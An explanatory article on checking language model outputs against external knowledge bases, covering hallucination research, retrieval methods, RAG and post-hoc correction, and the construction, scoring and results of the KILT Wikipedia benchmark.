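# Correcting language model outputs with external knowledge bases, and the KILT benchmark

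## Why models are checked against outside sources

Correcting a language model with an external knowledge base means checking what the model has written against an outside collection of information and fixing whatever the collection contradicts. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow others, and uses those patterns to write new text. Language models power assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and they write just as fluently when they are wrong. Researchers usually call a fluent falsehood a hallucination.

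The outside collection, or knowledge base, can be an encyclopedia, a set of clinical guidelines, a structured database or the whole web. For experiments, researchers often use a snapshot, a copy frozen at one date, so that systems tested years apart search the same text. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) tied eleven datasets to one snapshot of Wikipedia to test whether a system can give both a right answer and the page that supports it.

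### Where false statements come from

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained weights alone. The weights are numbers set during training, and they don't change until the developer trains the model again. A model whose training text stops in March therefore has no information about an election in June. If asked who won, it may still answer, quite possibly with the previous winner's name, because nothing in the weights marks that name as out of date.

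Outdated training data explains only some of the errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that a model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

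A model can pick up spelling from patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to a date. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by way of a simpler task, sorting pieces of text into valid ones and errors. Half of the test items come from the (error-free) training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the sorting: count a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. Then

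$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of test items it sorts wrongly, and $|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between the probability the model gives to the texts it counts as valid and the probability those texts have in the training data. Ordinary training keeps that gap small. For birthdays the middle term is small too, since every right date has 364 wrong ones. If the model sorts no better than chance, err<sub>sort</sub> is 1/2 and the bound is close to 1, so the model will nearly always be wrong on facts of this kind. The bound doesn't force errors on a model that answers "I don't know" to everything, but only because $\delta$ is very large when the output no longer resembles the training text.

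The same analysis gives a rule of thumb. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, a model that has had only its first round of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that models also have trouble with facts that the training text expresses inconsistently. Slight exposure to a subject may also be worse than none. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and research papers, but made things up more often when asked about real but obscure ones. A reasonable guess is that obscure things leave enough of a trace in the training text to make an attempt worthwhile.

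Later rounds of training teach models, to some extent, not to guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to how models are graded. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. A model that always guesses therefore ranks above an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Their analysis also covers models that can search, because guessing is still rewarded when a search doesn't settle the question.

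### Finding a passage

Retrieval picks out the passages in a knowledge base that are most relevant to a query. One family of methods counts the words a passage shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. In tf-idf (term frequency times inverse document frequency), a word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all passages to passages containing the word. For example, suppose the query is "capital of Mongolia" and there are 1,000 passages. "Of" occurs in all 1,000 and gets a weight of log(1) = 0, "capital" occurs in 100 and gets 1 (in base 10), and "Mongolia" occurs in 10 and gets 2. A passage's score is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the number of times the word occurs in the passage. A passage with "Mongolia" twice and "capital" once scores 5, while a passage about venture capital with "capital" three times scores 3.

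BM25 refines the same idea by adding less to the score for each repetition of a word and by lowering the scores of long passages, which tend to contain more occurrences of any word. With the weights above, common BM25 settings, and passages of average length, the venture capital passage's score falls from 3 to about 1.6, while the Mongolian passage's score falls only from 5 to 3.75.

Searching by word counts fails when the query and the passage use different words. A search for "heart attack" can miss a page that only uses "myocardial infarction". Vector retrieval avoids this problem by using a second model, an encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. In a toy version with two numbers per text, "heart attack" might become (0.9, 0.1), "myocardial infarction" (0.8, 0.2) and "panic attack" (0.2, 0.9). Multiplying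 the query's list by each page's list position by position and adding the results gives a similarity score of 0.74 for the infarction page and 0.27 for the panic page, even though only the panic page shares a word with the query. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers or more per text. They can lose exact names and figures, which word counting handles well, so many systems use both methods.

### Before writing or after

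In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves passages and gives them to the model with the question before the model writes its answer. In post-hoc correction, the model writes first, and the system then retrieves evidence about what it wrote and revises the text where the evidence contradicts it. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022) describe their post-hoc system, *RARR*, as a retrieval-augmented model with the retrieval moved to the end.

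Suppose someone asks for a short profile of a town. A RAG system searches for the town and has the model write from the results. A post-hoc system has the model write the profile from its weights, then looks up the mayor, the population and the founding year separately and corrects only the errors it finds. Its searches can be much more specific because it already has claims to check. Post-hoc correction also works on text from any model, including one whose weights only the developer can access.

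In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) notes that a complete draft gives a search more to go on but also introduces more unsupported assumptions. If the draft is about the wrong Springfield, every later query will be too. But if the error is one unsupported detail in an otherwise good answer, correcting that detail preserves more of the useful work than starting again. Developers have good reason to combine RAG with checks on the draft, because answers produced with RAG still need plenty of checking.

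Gao and colleagues collect earlier findings that models given retrieved passages can add information the passages do not contain, ignore the passages, or contradict them. Ignoring a passage is sometimes right, because a model gives a better answer when it disregards a badly retrieved one. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes a public ranking that the company Vectara has kept since 2023 and reports that models still frequently introduce unsupported or contradictory statements, even when the passage is relevant.

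The additions can be hard to spot. In one case from Fan and colleagues, a model cited the paper behind SimpleQA, a test made of short factual questions, and said the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. The citation was correct, but the claim was wrong because SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time. A reader would have to open the paper to notice the error.

Across the research questions in that study, searching the web cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking. Content that the cited source did not support remained much more common, falling from 83.9% to 29.5% for the Anthropic model and from 73.8% to 51.6% for the OpenAI one. Part of the cause is that many papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results.

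### Truth, support and use

The SimpleQA case shows why asking whether a model's output is right is too coarse. People conflate whether a claim is true, whether a given source supports it, and whether the model used that source to produce it, though these questions can have different answers.

Huang's example shows that whether an answer is true is separate from whether a passage supports it. A user asks who holds an office, and the model is given a stale document, which was correct when written but names the previous holder. If the model copies that name, the passage fully supports its answer, but the answer is false. If the model gives the current name from its weights, the answer is true, but the passage does not support it.

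A claim has attribution when a source supports it. Gao and colleagues use a test from Rashkin and others (2021), which a claim passes if an ordinary reader who saw the source would agree to the sentence "According to this source, …" followed by the claim. A claim can pass this test and still be false, so Gao and colleagues mostly avoid the term "fact-checking". Finding several pages that agree does not necessarily help, because they may all copy one article.

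It is harder to establish whether the model used the source, because an answer that matches the passage might have been the same without it. Huang describes experiments that replace the passage with a plausible false one, or move it elsewhere in the prompt, and check whether the answer changes. A false passage that contradicts the model's parametric knowledge creates a knowledge conflict, and the answer shows which of the two the model followed. This matters to anyone who maintains a knowledge base, because updating the passages will not change answers that never depended on them.

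In post-hoc correction, evidence is attached after the draft is written. The draft came from the model's weights (unless the model searched while writing), so the evidence did not influence any sentence that survives unchanged. The evidence may still be fine for a reader who only wants to check the sentence, but it would be misleading as an account of how the model arrived at it.

Most automatic checking tests whether evidence supports a statement, and it relies on entailment. A passage entails a statement if a reader who accepts the passage would conclude that the statement is true. A verifier, typically itself a language model, makes this judgement and returns one of three verdicts. If the evidence reads "The bridge opened in 1932", the claim that the bridge opened in the 1930s is supported, the claim that it opened in 1954 is refuted, and the claim that it cost more than planned is unverifiable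 because the evidence doesn't mention cost. The verdict depends on the evidence as well as the claim, so an unverifiable claim may still be true, and another passage might settle it. A system that deletes every unverifiable claim will therefore remove true statements whenever its knowledge base has gaps.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites work from 2023 in which models judging entailment relied on whether the statement was familiar from their training text rather than on the passage they were given. A verifier that does this will pass well-known claims that the evidence does not support, including the popular misconceptions it was meant to catch.

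### From checking people to correcting models

The methods began with claims written by people. FEVER, a dataset from 2018, requires a system to find sentences in Wikipedia that bear on a claim and to label the claim as supported or refuted, but not to correct it. Thorne and Vlachos (2021) used FEVER's Wikipedia material to train a model to rewrite a claim so that it agrees with several retrieved snippets. Search and revision can also be applied to text written by a model, but that text includes dialogue and chains of reasoning, which look little like single encyclopedic claims. Gao and colleagues found that the existing editors, which were not designed for such text, did not always handle it well, and they developed RARR to try to edit the output of any model.

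### How often current models err

How often models make factual errors depends heavily on what they are asked. Fan and colleagues put difficult questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming to models over three turns of conversation, and asked for citations. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average error rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it; for GPT-5.2-thinking the figures were 53.8% and 38.2%. These figures average the share of bad claims in three fields with the share of bad responses in programming. On legal questions, GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate rose slightly with search, from 33.5% to 35.6%. Outside programming, a claim counted as an error if its citation failed to support it, so some of these errors are presumably true statements with bad references. Error rates are much lower on easier material. With search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly,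 and OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect, against 12.9% for the older GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all of these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. OpenAI chose this set for its difficulty, so it overstates the error rate in everyday use.

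## How the KILT benchmark is built

By 2020, many datasets tested systems that look things up in Wikipedia, but they used copies of it from different dates. To try a system on a second dataset, researchers had to process millions of pages again and rebuild the index, the structure that makes a collection searchable. If the system then did worse, they couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a harder task or a different copy. According to Meta AI's *Introducing KILT, a new unified benchmark for knowledge-intensive NLP tasks* (2020), preparing the text takes a long time and can strongly affect results.

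Petroni and colleagues built KILT on a single snapshot to remove both problems. The name stands for Knowledge Intensive Language Tasks, which are tasks that even a person would need to consult a large body of information to complete. KILT reuses questions from existing datasets. Much of the work therefore went into finding evidence for each question in the shared snapshot.

### One copy of Wikipedia

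The snapshot dates from 1 August 2019. According to the project's README file, it contains 5,903,530 articles and the download is 34.76 GiB (about 37 gigabytes). Each article is a record with a title, an identifying number and the text, split into a list of paragraphs, section headings and bullet points. The record also holds the article's links and categories and the web address of the last revision before the snapshot. Because the paragraphs are numbered, a dataset can give the location of its evidence down to the character.

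About 28% of the articles contain evidence for any example in the eleven datasets. The other 4.3 million make the search realistic, since a system has to pick the right article out of many wrong ones.

Researchers who use KILT's Wikipedia snapshot don't all search the same collection, so their retrieval results may not be comparable. Petroni and colleagues cut the articles into 22.2 million passages of 100 words for their vector retriever and left out bulleted lists. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, indexed about 92.3 million paragraphs from the same snapshot. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, used only 1.7 million paragraphs, drawn from the documents relevant to the questions they had sampled. They warn that this may make their retrieval success rates optimistic.

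Researchers also use the snapshot without KILT's own questions. For example, *ReLiK* (Orlando, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2024) matched names in several outside text collections to the snapshot's articles. KILT is entirely in English, while *FactNet* (2026) describes a much larger resource with evidence in 316 languages.

### Five tasks and eleven datasets

The eleven datasets cover five tasks. In the table below, the claim about Angela Lansbury comes from a copy of the original FEVER data on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models. The Einstein answer and the conversation about tulips are illustrations, not records from the datasets.

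| Task | Datasets | Example input | Output | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | FEVER | "Angela Lansbury isn't an actress." | Refuted | A sentence in the article "Angela Lansbury" |
| Entity linking | AIDA CoNLL-YAGO, WNED-WIKI, WNED-CWEB | A football report with a tag around the words "European Cup" | UEFA Champions League | The whole article "UEFA Champions League" |
| Slot filling | T-REx, Zero Shot RE | Albert Einstein, educated_at | ETH Zurich | A sentence that gives the place where Einstein studied |
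| Open-domain question answering | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, TriviaQA, ELI5 | "who is playing the halftime show at super bowl 2016" | Coldplay | The band's name in the article "Super Bowl 50 halftime show" |
| Dialogue | Wizard of Wikipedia | A conversation about tulips, ending with a question about when they reached Europe | "In the 16th century, from the Ottoman Empire." | A sentence in the article "Tulip" |

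Fact checking is the task closest to correction, because the system must judge a finished statement. KILT combines the original FEVER claims with those of a second edition, FEVER 2.0, which contains claims meant to cause systems to make errors. About 16% of the claims require combining several pieces of evidence.

In entity linking, the system decides which article a name refers to. The answer is the article's title and the evidence is the article itself, so a system that answers correctly has also found the evidence. WNED-WIKI and WNED-CWEB have no training data of their own, and they test whether a system can link names in kinds of text it hasn't trained on.

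Slot filling means supplying a missing fact about a person or thing, for instance to fill in a database. T-REx pairs facts with Wikipedia sentences automatically and provides about 71% of all the items in KILT. Zero Shot RE is much smaller and tests systems on 24 kinds of relation that don't appear in its training set. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that slot filling has shortcuts. In Zero Shot RE, looking up the subject's name as an article title always works, and a structured database such as Wikidata could supply every answer. They kept the task to find out whether a general system could get the facts out of ordinary text.

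KILT includes four question-answering datasets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and KILT keeps only those with an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). HotpotQA questions require information from two articles. The KILT release contains only question numbers for TriviaQA, so users have to fetch the questions from the original dataset. ELI5 questions come from the Reddit forum *Explain Like I'm Five* and call for explanations, which are much harder to trace to one passage.

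In Wizard of Wikipedia, a system writes the next turn in a conversation. The original dataset provided a short list of candidate facts at every turn. Petroni and colleagues removed the list, so the system has to search all of Wikipedia.

KILT has about 3.2 million items, roughly 97% of them for training. The rest form development sets, which researchers use while they build and tune a system, and test sets for the final score. Petroni and colleagues withhold the test answers, and researchers upload their system's output to a website that scores it. The Natural Questions test set is new and comes from an unpublished part of the original data, so nobody could have tuned a system on it beforehand.

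### What a record contains

All eleven datasets use the same format. Every record has an identifier, an input and a list of acceptable outputs, and each output can carry its own provenance. This is a shortened version of the Super Bowl record in Hugging Face's *kilt_tasks*:

```
{
  "id": "-5004457603684974952",
  "input": "who is playing the halftime show at super bowl 2016",
  "output": [
    {
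      "answer": "Coldplay",
      "provenance": [
        {
          "wikipedia_id": "45267196",
          "title": "Super Bowl 50 halftime show",
          "start_paragraph_id": 1,
          "start_character": 178,
          "end_paragraph_id": 1,
          "end_character": 186,
          "bleu_score": 1.0
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The character positions mark the word "Coldplay" in the article's first paragraph. The last field measures how well the old evidence matched the new snapshot.

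An answer can have several provenance sets, but a system needs only one complete set. For example, the original FEVER data has one set for the claim that Angela Lansbury isn't an actress with a sentence from her article. Another set combines a different sentence from that article with the article on the Laurence Olivier Award. Thirty per cent of FEVER claims have more than one valid set.

Real records are less regular than the format suggests. The full Super Bowl record has seven outputs. Three give Coldplay, Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as separate answers, each with its own provenance, so "Bruno Mars" alone counts as a right answer. Two give longer answers that name all three performers but have no provenance. The last two have provenance but no answer. Software for KILT has to handle all of these cases.

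### Moving old evidence to the new snapshot

The original evidence pointed to places in older copies of Wikipedia. By August 2019 editors had renamed articles, rewritten sentences and deleted passages. Petroni and colleagues therefore had to find the evidence again:

1. They matched each old article to one in the snapshot. If the title had changed, they followed Wikipedia's redirect from the old title to the new one.
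2. They searched the whole article for the stretch of text with the highest BLEU score against the old evidence, and took the shortest stretch if there was a tie.
3. They replaced the old evidence with the new text and stored the score in the record.
4. In the development and test sets, they removed every output for which any piece of evidence scored below 0.5.

BLEU is a measure from machine translation that compares two texts by the runs of words they share. Let $p_n$ be the share of $n$-word runs in the new text that also occur in the old one. In its usual form,

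$$\text{BLEU} = B \cdot (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty for short texts. It equals 1 if the new text is at least as long as the old one, and otherwise $e^{1-r/c}$, where $r$ is the length of the old text and $c$ the length of the new one.

BLEU measures overlap in wording, which is only a rough guide to whether the evidence still supports the answer. For example, if the old evidence was "The bridge opened in 1932 after six years of work" and an editor has since changed the year to 1954, 9 of the 10 words still match, as do 7 of the 9 two-word runs, 5 of the 8 three-word runs and 3 of the 7 four-word runs. The score is 0.66, so the item stays in the test set even though the evidence now contradicts its answer. If the editor had instead kept the year but rewritten the sentence as "Construction took six years and traffic first crossed in 1932", no three-word run would match.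 The score would be 0 and the item would be removed, although the article would still support the answer.

The 0.5 threshold removed 18% of development and test items on average, excluding entity linking, which required only a matching title. FEVER used the oldest copy of Wikipedia and lost the most, 26% of its development items and 28% of its test items. HotpotQA lost about 23% of each, probably in part because its questions need more than two pieces of evidence on average and a single bad match removed an item. Wizard of Wikipedia lost only about 12%.

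The losses are unlikely to be random. An item survived if editors had barely changed the wording of its evidence, so KILT probably has too few questions about things that change, which are the questions where looking something up should help most. The snapshot also fixes the right answers as of August 2019, so a system that searches today's Wikipedia can lose points for answers that are correct now.

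To see whether the move had made the tasks easier or harder, Petroni and colleagues compared some of their results with published ones. On the Natural Questions development set, a system built on the vector retriever DPR gave exactly the expected answer 42.6% of the time, compared with 41.5% in earlier work. A Wizard of Wikipedia system dropped from 14.3 to 11.5 on a measure of word overlap. They attribute the drop to the missing list of candidate facts, which seems plausible.

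### Asking crowd workers for more evidence

KILT's headline scores give credit for an answer only if the system also returns the marked articles, so missing provenance can lower a good system's score. Natural Questions originally had one marked article per question, even when other articles contained the same answer. ELI5's supporting documents had been gathered automatically and might not support the answers. Petroni and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look for more evidence for the development and test sets of both datasets.

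For each question, the workers saw four passages in random order and marked those with enough evidence to answer it. The passages came from four retrieval systems: one counted words, one looked up the people and things named in the question, and two used vectors. A passage also had to have at least 10% word overlap with a known answer. For Natural Questions, the workers also saw the original evidence, which checked their work and exposed questions that could no longer be answered from the snapshot. Three workers judged each passage, and it became provenance if at least two accepted it.

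Petroni and colleagues measured how well the workers agreed with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two workers agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.3 for Natural Questions and 0.1 for ELI5. If workers accepted half of all passages, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and these values would correspond to 65% and 55% agreement.

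Agreement among annotators is low for Natural Questions and very low for ELI5. Petroni and colleagues explain that ELI5 questions are more complex and that Wikipedia doesn't always contain support for a free-form explanation. With so little agreement, a vote of two out of three can't make the ELI5 evidence very reliable. A system that fails to find the marked article may have found another good one.

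The campaign raised the average number of evidence articles per Natural Questions item from 1 to 1.57. It also led Petroni and colleagues to drop about 8% of the questions they had kept after the move to the new snapshot. In the test set, the BLEU threshold removed 287 of the 1,841 questions and the campaign removed another 110, leaving 1,444. For ELI5, they obtained provenance for 1,507 of 3,000 development questions and 600 of 2,000 test questions.

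Petroni and colleagues warn that the provenance may still be incomplete, because Wikipedia repeats the same facts in many places. The gaps probably favour some systems over others, because workers mostly judged passages that the four retrieval systems had found. A new system that finds good evidence elsewhere may get no credit for it. The other nine datasets had no such annotation campaign.

### Why every item has an answer

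KILT includes only items whose evidence is in the snapshot. Petroni and colleagues agree that a system should recognise questions it can't answer, but they considered the benchmark hard enough without such questions and left them for future work.

The rule changed FEVER most. The original dataset has a third label, "not enough info", for claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. These claims have no evidence to match to the new snapshot, and articles written or expanded after the FEVER copy might support or refute them, so there was no way to tell whether the label still applied. Petroni and colleagues removed all the claims with this label and kept only supported and refuted ones. Von Däniken and colleagues still list three labels for FEVER in their description of the KILT data, although they later attribute its high scores to there being only two possible answers.

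KILT also drops the unanswerable items from Zero Shot RE. Each one paired a question with a random sentence that probably didn't contain the answer, but the answer is available to a system that can search all of Wikipedia.

KILT has no items on which the right verdict is that the evidence is inconclusive. This is a serious gap in a test of correction, because a verifier has to recognise such cases. KILT also never penalises a system for always answering, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise in other benchmarks.

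With only two labels, a system can also do well on FEVER without the evidence. Von Däniken and colleagues tested three models. When the search had missed some of the marked evidence but the model answered anyway, the answer was right 81% to 94% of the time on FEVER, depending on the model and the search method, compared with 16% to 29% on Natural Questions. Guessing would get about half of the FEVER claims right. The models may also have known the facts already or found support in unmarked passages. Because the benchmark has no unanswerable questions, the study treats "I don't know" as the correct response whenever the search has missed the marked evidence. This is a reasonable substitute, but it only tests what a model does after a failed search. Later experiments remove documents from the knowledge base to test what happens when there is nothing to find.

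Petroni and colleagues applied the BLEU threshold only to the development and test sets and kept every training item, however poor the match. Some of TriviaQA's evidence was already unreliable before KILT, because its creators found evidence by searching articles for the answer. They estimate that the articles support the answer only 79.7% of the time.

Even the Natural Questions development set, which went through both the threshold and the crowd check, has gaps in its annotations. Ross and colleagues needed questions with a known answer and a marked article that contains it, so they discarded 446 of the 2,837 questions, or about 16%. Of these, 87 had no listed answer or no marked article. For the other 359, either none of the marked articles contained a listed answer, or the list was missing correct answers, so a model could answer correctly and get no credit. Some of the 446 may well be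 answerable from the snapshot, but their annotations are not good enough to score a system fairly.

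## What KILT scores measure and what systems have achieved

KILT scores a system on its answers, the Wikipedia pages it returns as evidence, and both together. An answer earns points toward the combined measure, the KILT score, only if the system also ranks the pages marked as evidence in the benchmark above all others. KILT scores are usually much lower than answer scores, and answering without good evidence explains only part of the gap.

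### Scoring the answer

Petroni and colleagues kept the measure that researchers already used for each dataset. FEVER, entity linking and slot filling use accuracy, the share of outputs that are identical to an accepted answer. Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA use exact match, which works the same way except that the scoring program first puts the output and the accepted answer in lower case and removes punctuation, articles and extra spaces.

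Longer outputs almost never match a reference word for word, so Wizard of Wikipedia uses F1, which measures how many words the two texts share. If the output has $a$ words, the reference has $b$ words and they have $c$ words in common,

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{a+b}$$

ELI5 uses ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account. It replaces $c$ with $\ell$, the length of the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In its balanced form,

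$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{a+b}$$

If the reference is "Cincinnati, Ohio" and the output is "Ohio, Cincinnati", F1 is 1 because both words match. ROUGE-L is 0.5 because only one of the two words can match in order, and exact match is 0.

### Scoring the evidence

For each item, a system submits a ranked list of pages. Suppose a provenance set contains $R$ pages, and $r$ of them are among the first $R$ pages on the list. Then

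$$\text{R-precision} = \frac{r}{R}$$

If an item has several provenance sets, the best result counts. Most items need only one page, so their R-precision is 1 if the top-ranked page is a marked one and 0 otherwise.

Recall@k looks further down the list but asks for every provenance set:

$$\text{Recall@}k = \frac{w}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of provenance sets and $w$ is the number that are complete within the first $k$ pages. The scoring program gives a two-page set the position of its lower-ranked page, after removing the other page from the list. Recall@5 can be lower than R-precision even though it covers more of the list. For example, a system that finds one of three valid sets gets an R-precision of 1 but a Recall@5 of 1/3.

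The KILT score multiplies each answer's score $s_i$ by 1 if R-precision is exactly 1 and by 0 otherwise, then averages over all $N$ items:

$$\text{KILT score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{R-precision}_i = 1]$$

The names follow the answer measure, so KILT-EM is the version for exact match and KILT-F1 the version for F1.

As an example, take a question in the style of HotpotQA: "In which city was the director of *Jaws* born?" The accepted answer is "Cincinnati, Ohio", and the provenance set has two pages, "Jaws (film)" and "Steven Spielberg". Three imaginary systems respond as follows:

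| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Cincinnati, Ohio | Cincinnati, Ohio | Cincinnati |
| First page | Jaws (film) | Jaws (film) | Steven Spielberg |
| Second page | Steven Spielberg | Jaws (novel) | Jaws (film) |
| Third page | Jaws 2 | Steven Spielberg | Jaws 2 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F1 and ROUGE-L | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| R-precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
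| Recall@5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| KILT-EM | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| KILT-F1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

System B gives the right answer and finds both pages, but it gets no KILT points because a page about the novel ranks second. System C gets no exact-match point because its answer leaves out the state. If System A had written "cincinnati, ohio" in lower case, it would have kept its exact-match point but lost its accuracy point.

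### The 2020 baselines

Petroni and colleagues tested several systems as baselines for later work. BART, a language model with 406 million parameters, answered using only its weights. The original RAG model, which gave the general method its name, combined BART with the vector retriever DPR and trained the two together. The last column of the table shows the share of RAG's answer points that it lost because it did not rank the marked pages at the top of its list.

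| Dataset | BART, no retrieval | RAG, answer score | RAG, KILT score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 78.93 | 86.31 | 53.45 | 38% |
| AIDA CoNLL-YAGO | 77.55 | 72.62 | 72.62 | 0% |
| WNED-WIKI | 45.91 | 48.07 | 48.07 | 0% |
| WNED-CWEB | 49.16 | 47.61 | 47.61 | 0% |
| T-REx | 45.06 | 59.20 | 23.12 | 61% |
| Zero Shot RE | 9.14 | 44.74 | 36.83 | 18% |
| Natural Questions | 21.75 | 44.39 | 32.69 | 26% |
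| HotpotQA | 15.37 | 26.97 | 3.21 | 88% |
| TriviaQA | 32.39 | 71.27 | 38.13 | 46% |
| ELI5 | 20.55 | 14.05 | 1.69 | 88% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 12.86 | 13.11 | 8.75 | 33% |

On FEVER, BART classified 78.93% of the claims correctly without retrieval, and adding retrieval raised this by only about seven points. Petroni and colleagues cite a 2020 classifier that reached 79.09% on the original FEVER claims, also without evidence. A good FEVER answer score is therefore weak evidence that a system can check claims against a source.

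HotpotQA has the largest gap among the short-answer datasets because every question needs two pages. RAG's average R-precision was 30.59, but much of that was half credit for finding one of the two pages. Its Recall@5 was 12.59, which means it ranked both pages in the top five for about one question in eight. Its KILT score could not have exceeded 12.59 even if every answer had been correct.

According to Petroni and colleagues, the systems generally ranked in the same order on KILT scores as on answer scores, but FEVER is an exception. BART with DPR had the best accuracy, 86.74, and a KILT score of 47.68. A BERT classifier with DPR had the best KILT score, 58.58, despite an accuracy of only 69.68. The classifier compared the claim with the first sentence of each retrieved page, took a majority vote, and re-ranked the pages by how strongly they backed the verdict, which made it much better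 at putting the right page first.

On KILT's three entity linking datasets, the KILT score equals accuracy because the answer names the evidence page. For the general models, Petroni and colleagues looked up the page whose title matched the output, so BART got a KILT score of 77.55 on AIDA CoNLL-YAGO without retrieving anything. BLINK, a specialised entity linker, scored 81.54.

Petroni and colleagues also tested whether one retriever could serve many tasks. The original DPR was trained only on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They trained a new version on eight of the datasets, with equal numbers of examples from each so that the huge T-REx did not dominate. R-precision rose on all eleven datasets. It went from 55.33 to 74.48 on FEVER, from 28.96 to 80.91 on Zero Shot RE and from 13.26 to 69.46 on T-REx. The largest gains were on tasks that the old version was never trained on. Sharing a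 retriever across tasks also seems to have some benefit of its own, since scores rose from 44.49 to 61.49 on TriviaQA, which the old version was already trained on, and from 10.67 to 15.5 on ELI5, which neither version was trained on.

Better retrieval raised the KILT score more than it raised answer accuracy. HyperAI's *Open Domain Question Answering On Kilt 1*, a copy of the HotpotQA leaderboard, shows that BART's exact match rose from 25.18 to 31.77 with the shared retriever, and its KILT-EM rose from 1.96 to 9.53.

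### Results since 2021

Between 2021 and 2024, much of the progress came from new ways to find pages and better ways to rank them. GENRE (2021) generated page titles word by word, restricted to titles that exist. SEAL (2022) generated phrases that occur in the text and looked up where they came from. Re2G (2022) merged the results of word counting and vector search, then re-ranked them with a slower model that read each passage together with the query. Atlas, an 11-billion-parameter system from the same period, achieved strong answer scores, including 93.5 on FEVER. *Re3val* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) generated titles and then re-ranked them using retrieved passages. It reached KILT scores of about 71 on FEVER, 51 on TriviaQA, 40 on Natural Questions and 24 on HotpotQA. Its HotpotQA score was well above SEAL's 18.06 in HyperAI's copy, where SEAL is listed as "intersect", but SEAL had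 better answers, with an exact match of 40.46 against about 36.

The next large step in answer scores came in January 2025. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, CoRAG, to search several times before it answers. Ordinary training data has only questions and final answers, so they had to create the steps in between:

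1. A language model breaks a training question into smaller questions, retrieves passages for each one and writes a short answer to it.
2. It repeats this up to 16 times per question, and the system keeps the chain that makes the known final answer most probable.
3. The model being trained learns to produce the next small question, its answer and the final answer.

In one example, the question was which wrestling team Mathew Thomas Rehwoldt belongs to. A single search led to the wrong answer, "WWE". CoRAG first searched for Rehwoldt's profession and found nothing. It then searched for his wrestling name, got "Aiden English", and used that name to find the right team, the Vaudevillains.

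CoRAG had the best score on every dataset that Wang and colleagues tested except FEVER:

| Dataset | RAG, 2020 | Best on the leaderboard before CoRAG | CoRAG, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 86.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| AIDA CoNLL-YAGO | 72.6 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| WNED-WIKI | 48.1 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| WNED-CWEB | 47.6 | 71.2 | 76.7 |
| T-REx | 59.2 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| Zero Shot RE | 44.7 | 85.3 | 87.2 |
| Natural Questions | 44.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
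| HotpotQA | 27.0 | 50.6 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA | 71.3 | 84.6 | 88.3 |

The chain of searches explains only a small part of CoRAG's improvement over older systems. On the HotpotQA development set, CoRAG scored 56.4 with a chain of one step and 59.9 with its best longer search. On Natural Questions the figures were 62.5 and 63.2. Most of the improvement probably comes from a stronger language model and better page-finding. Wang and colleagues trained a retriever and a re-ranker on KILT's data, and R-precision on the HotpotQA development set reached 78.2, compared with 30.76 for RAG in 2020. On FEVER it reached 92.3, compared with 63.5.

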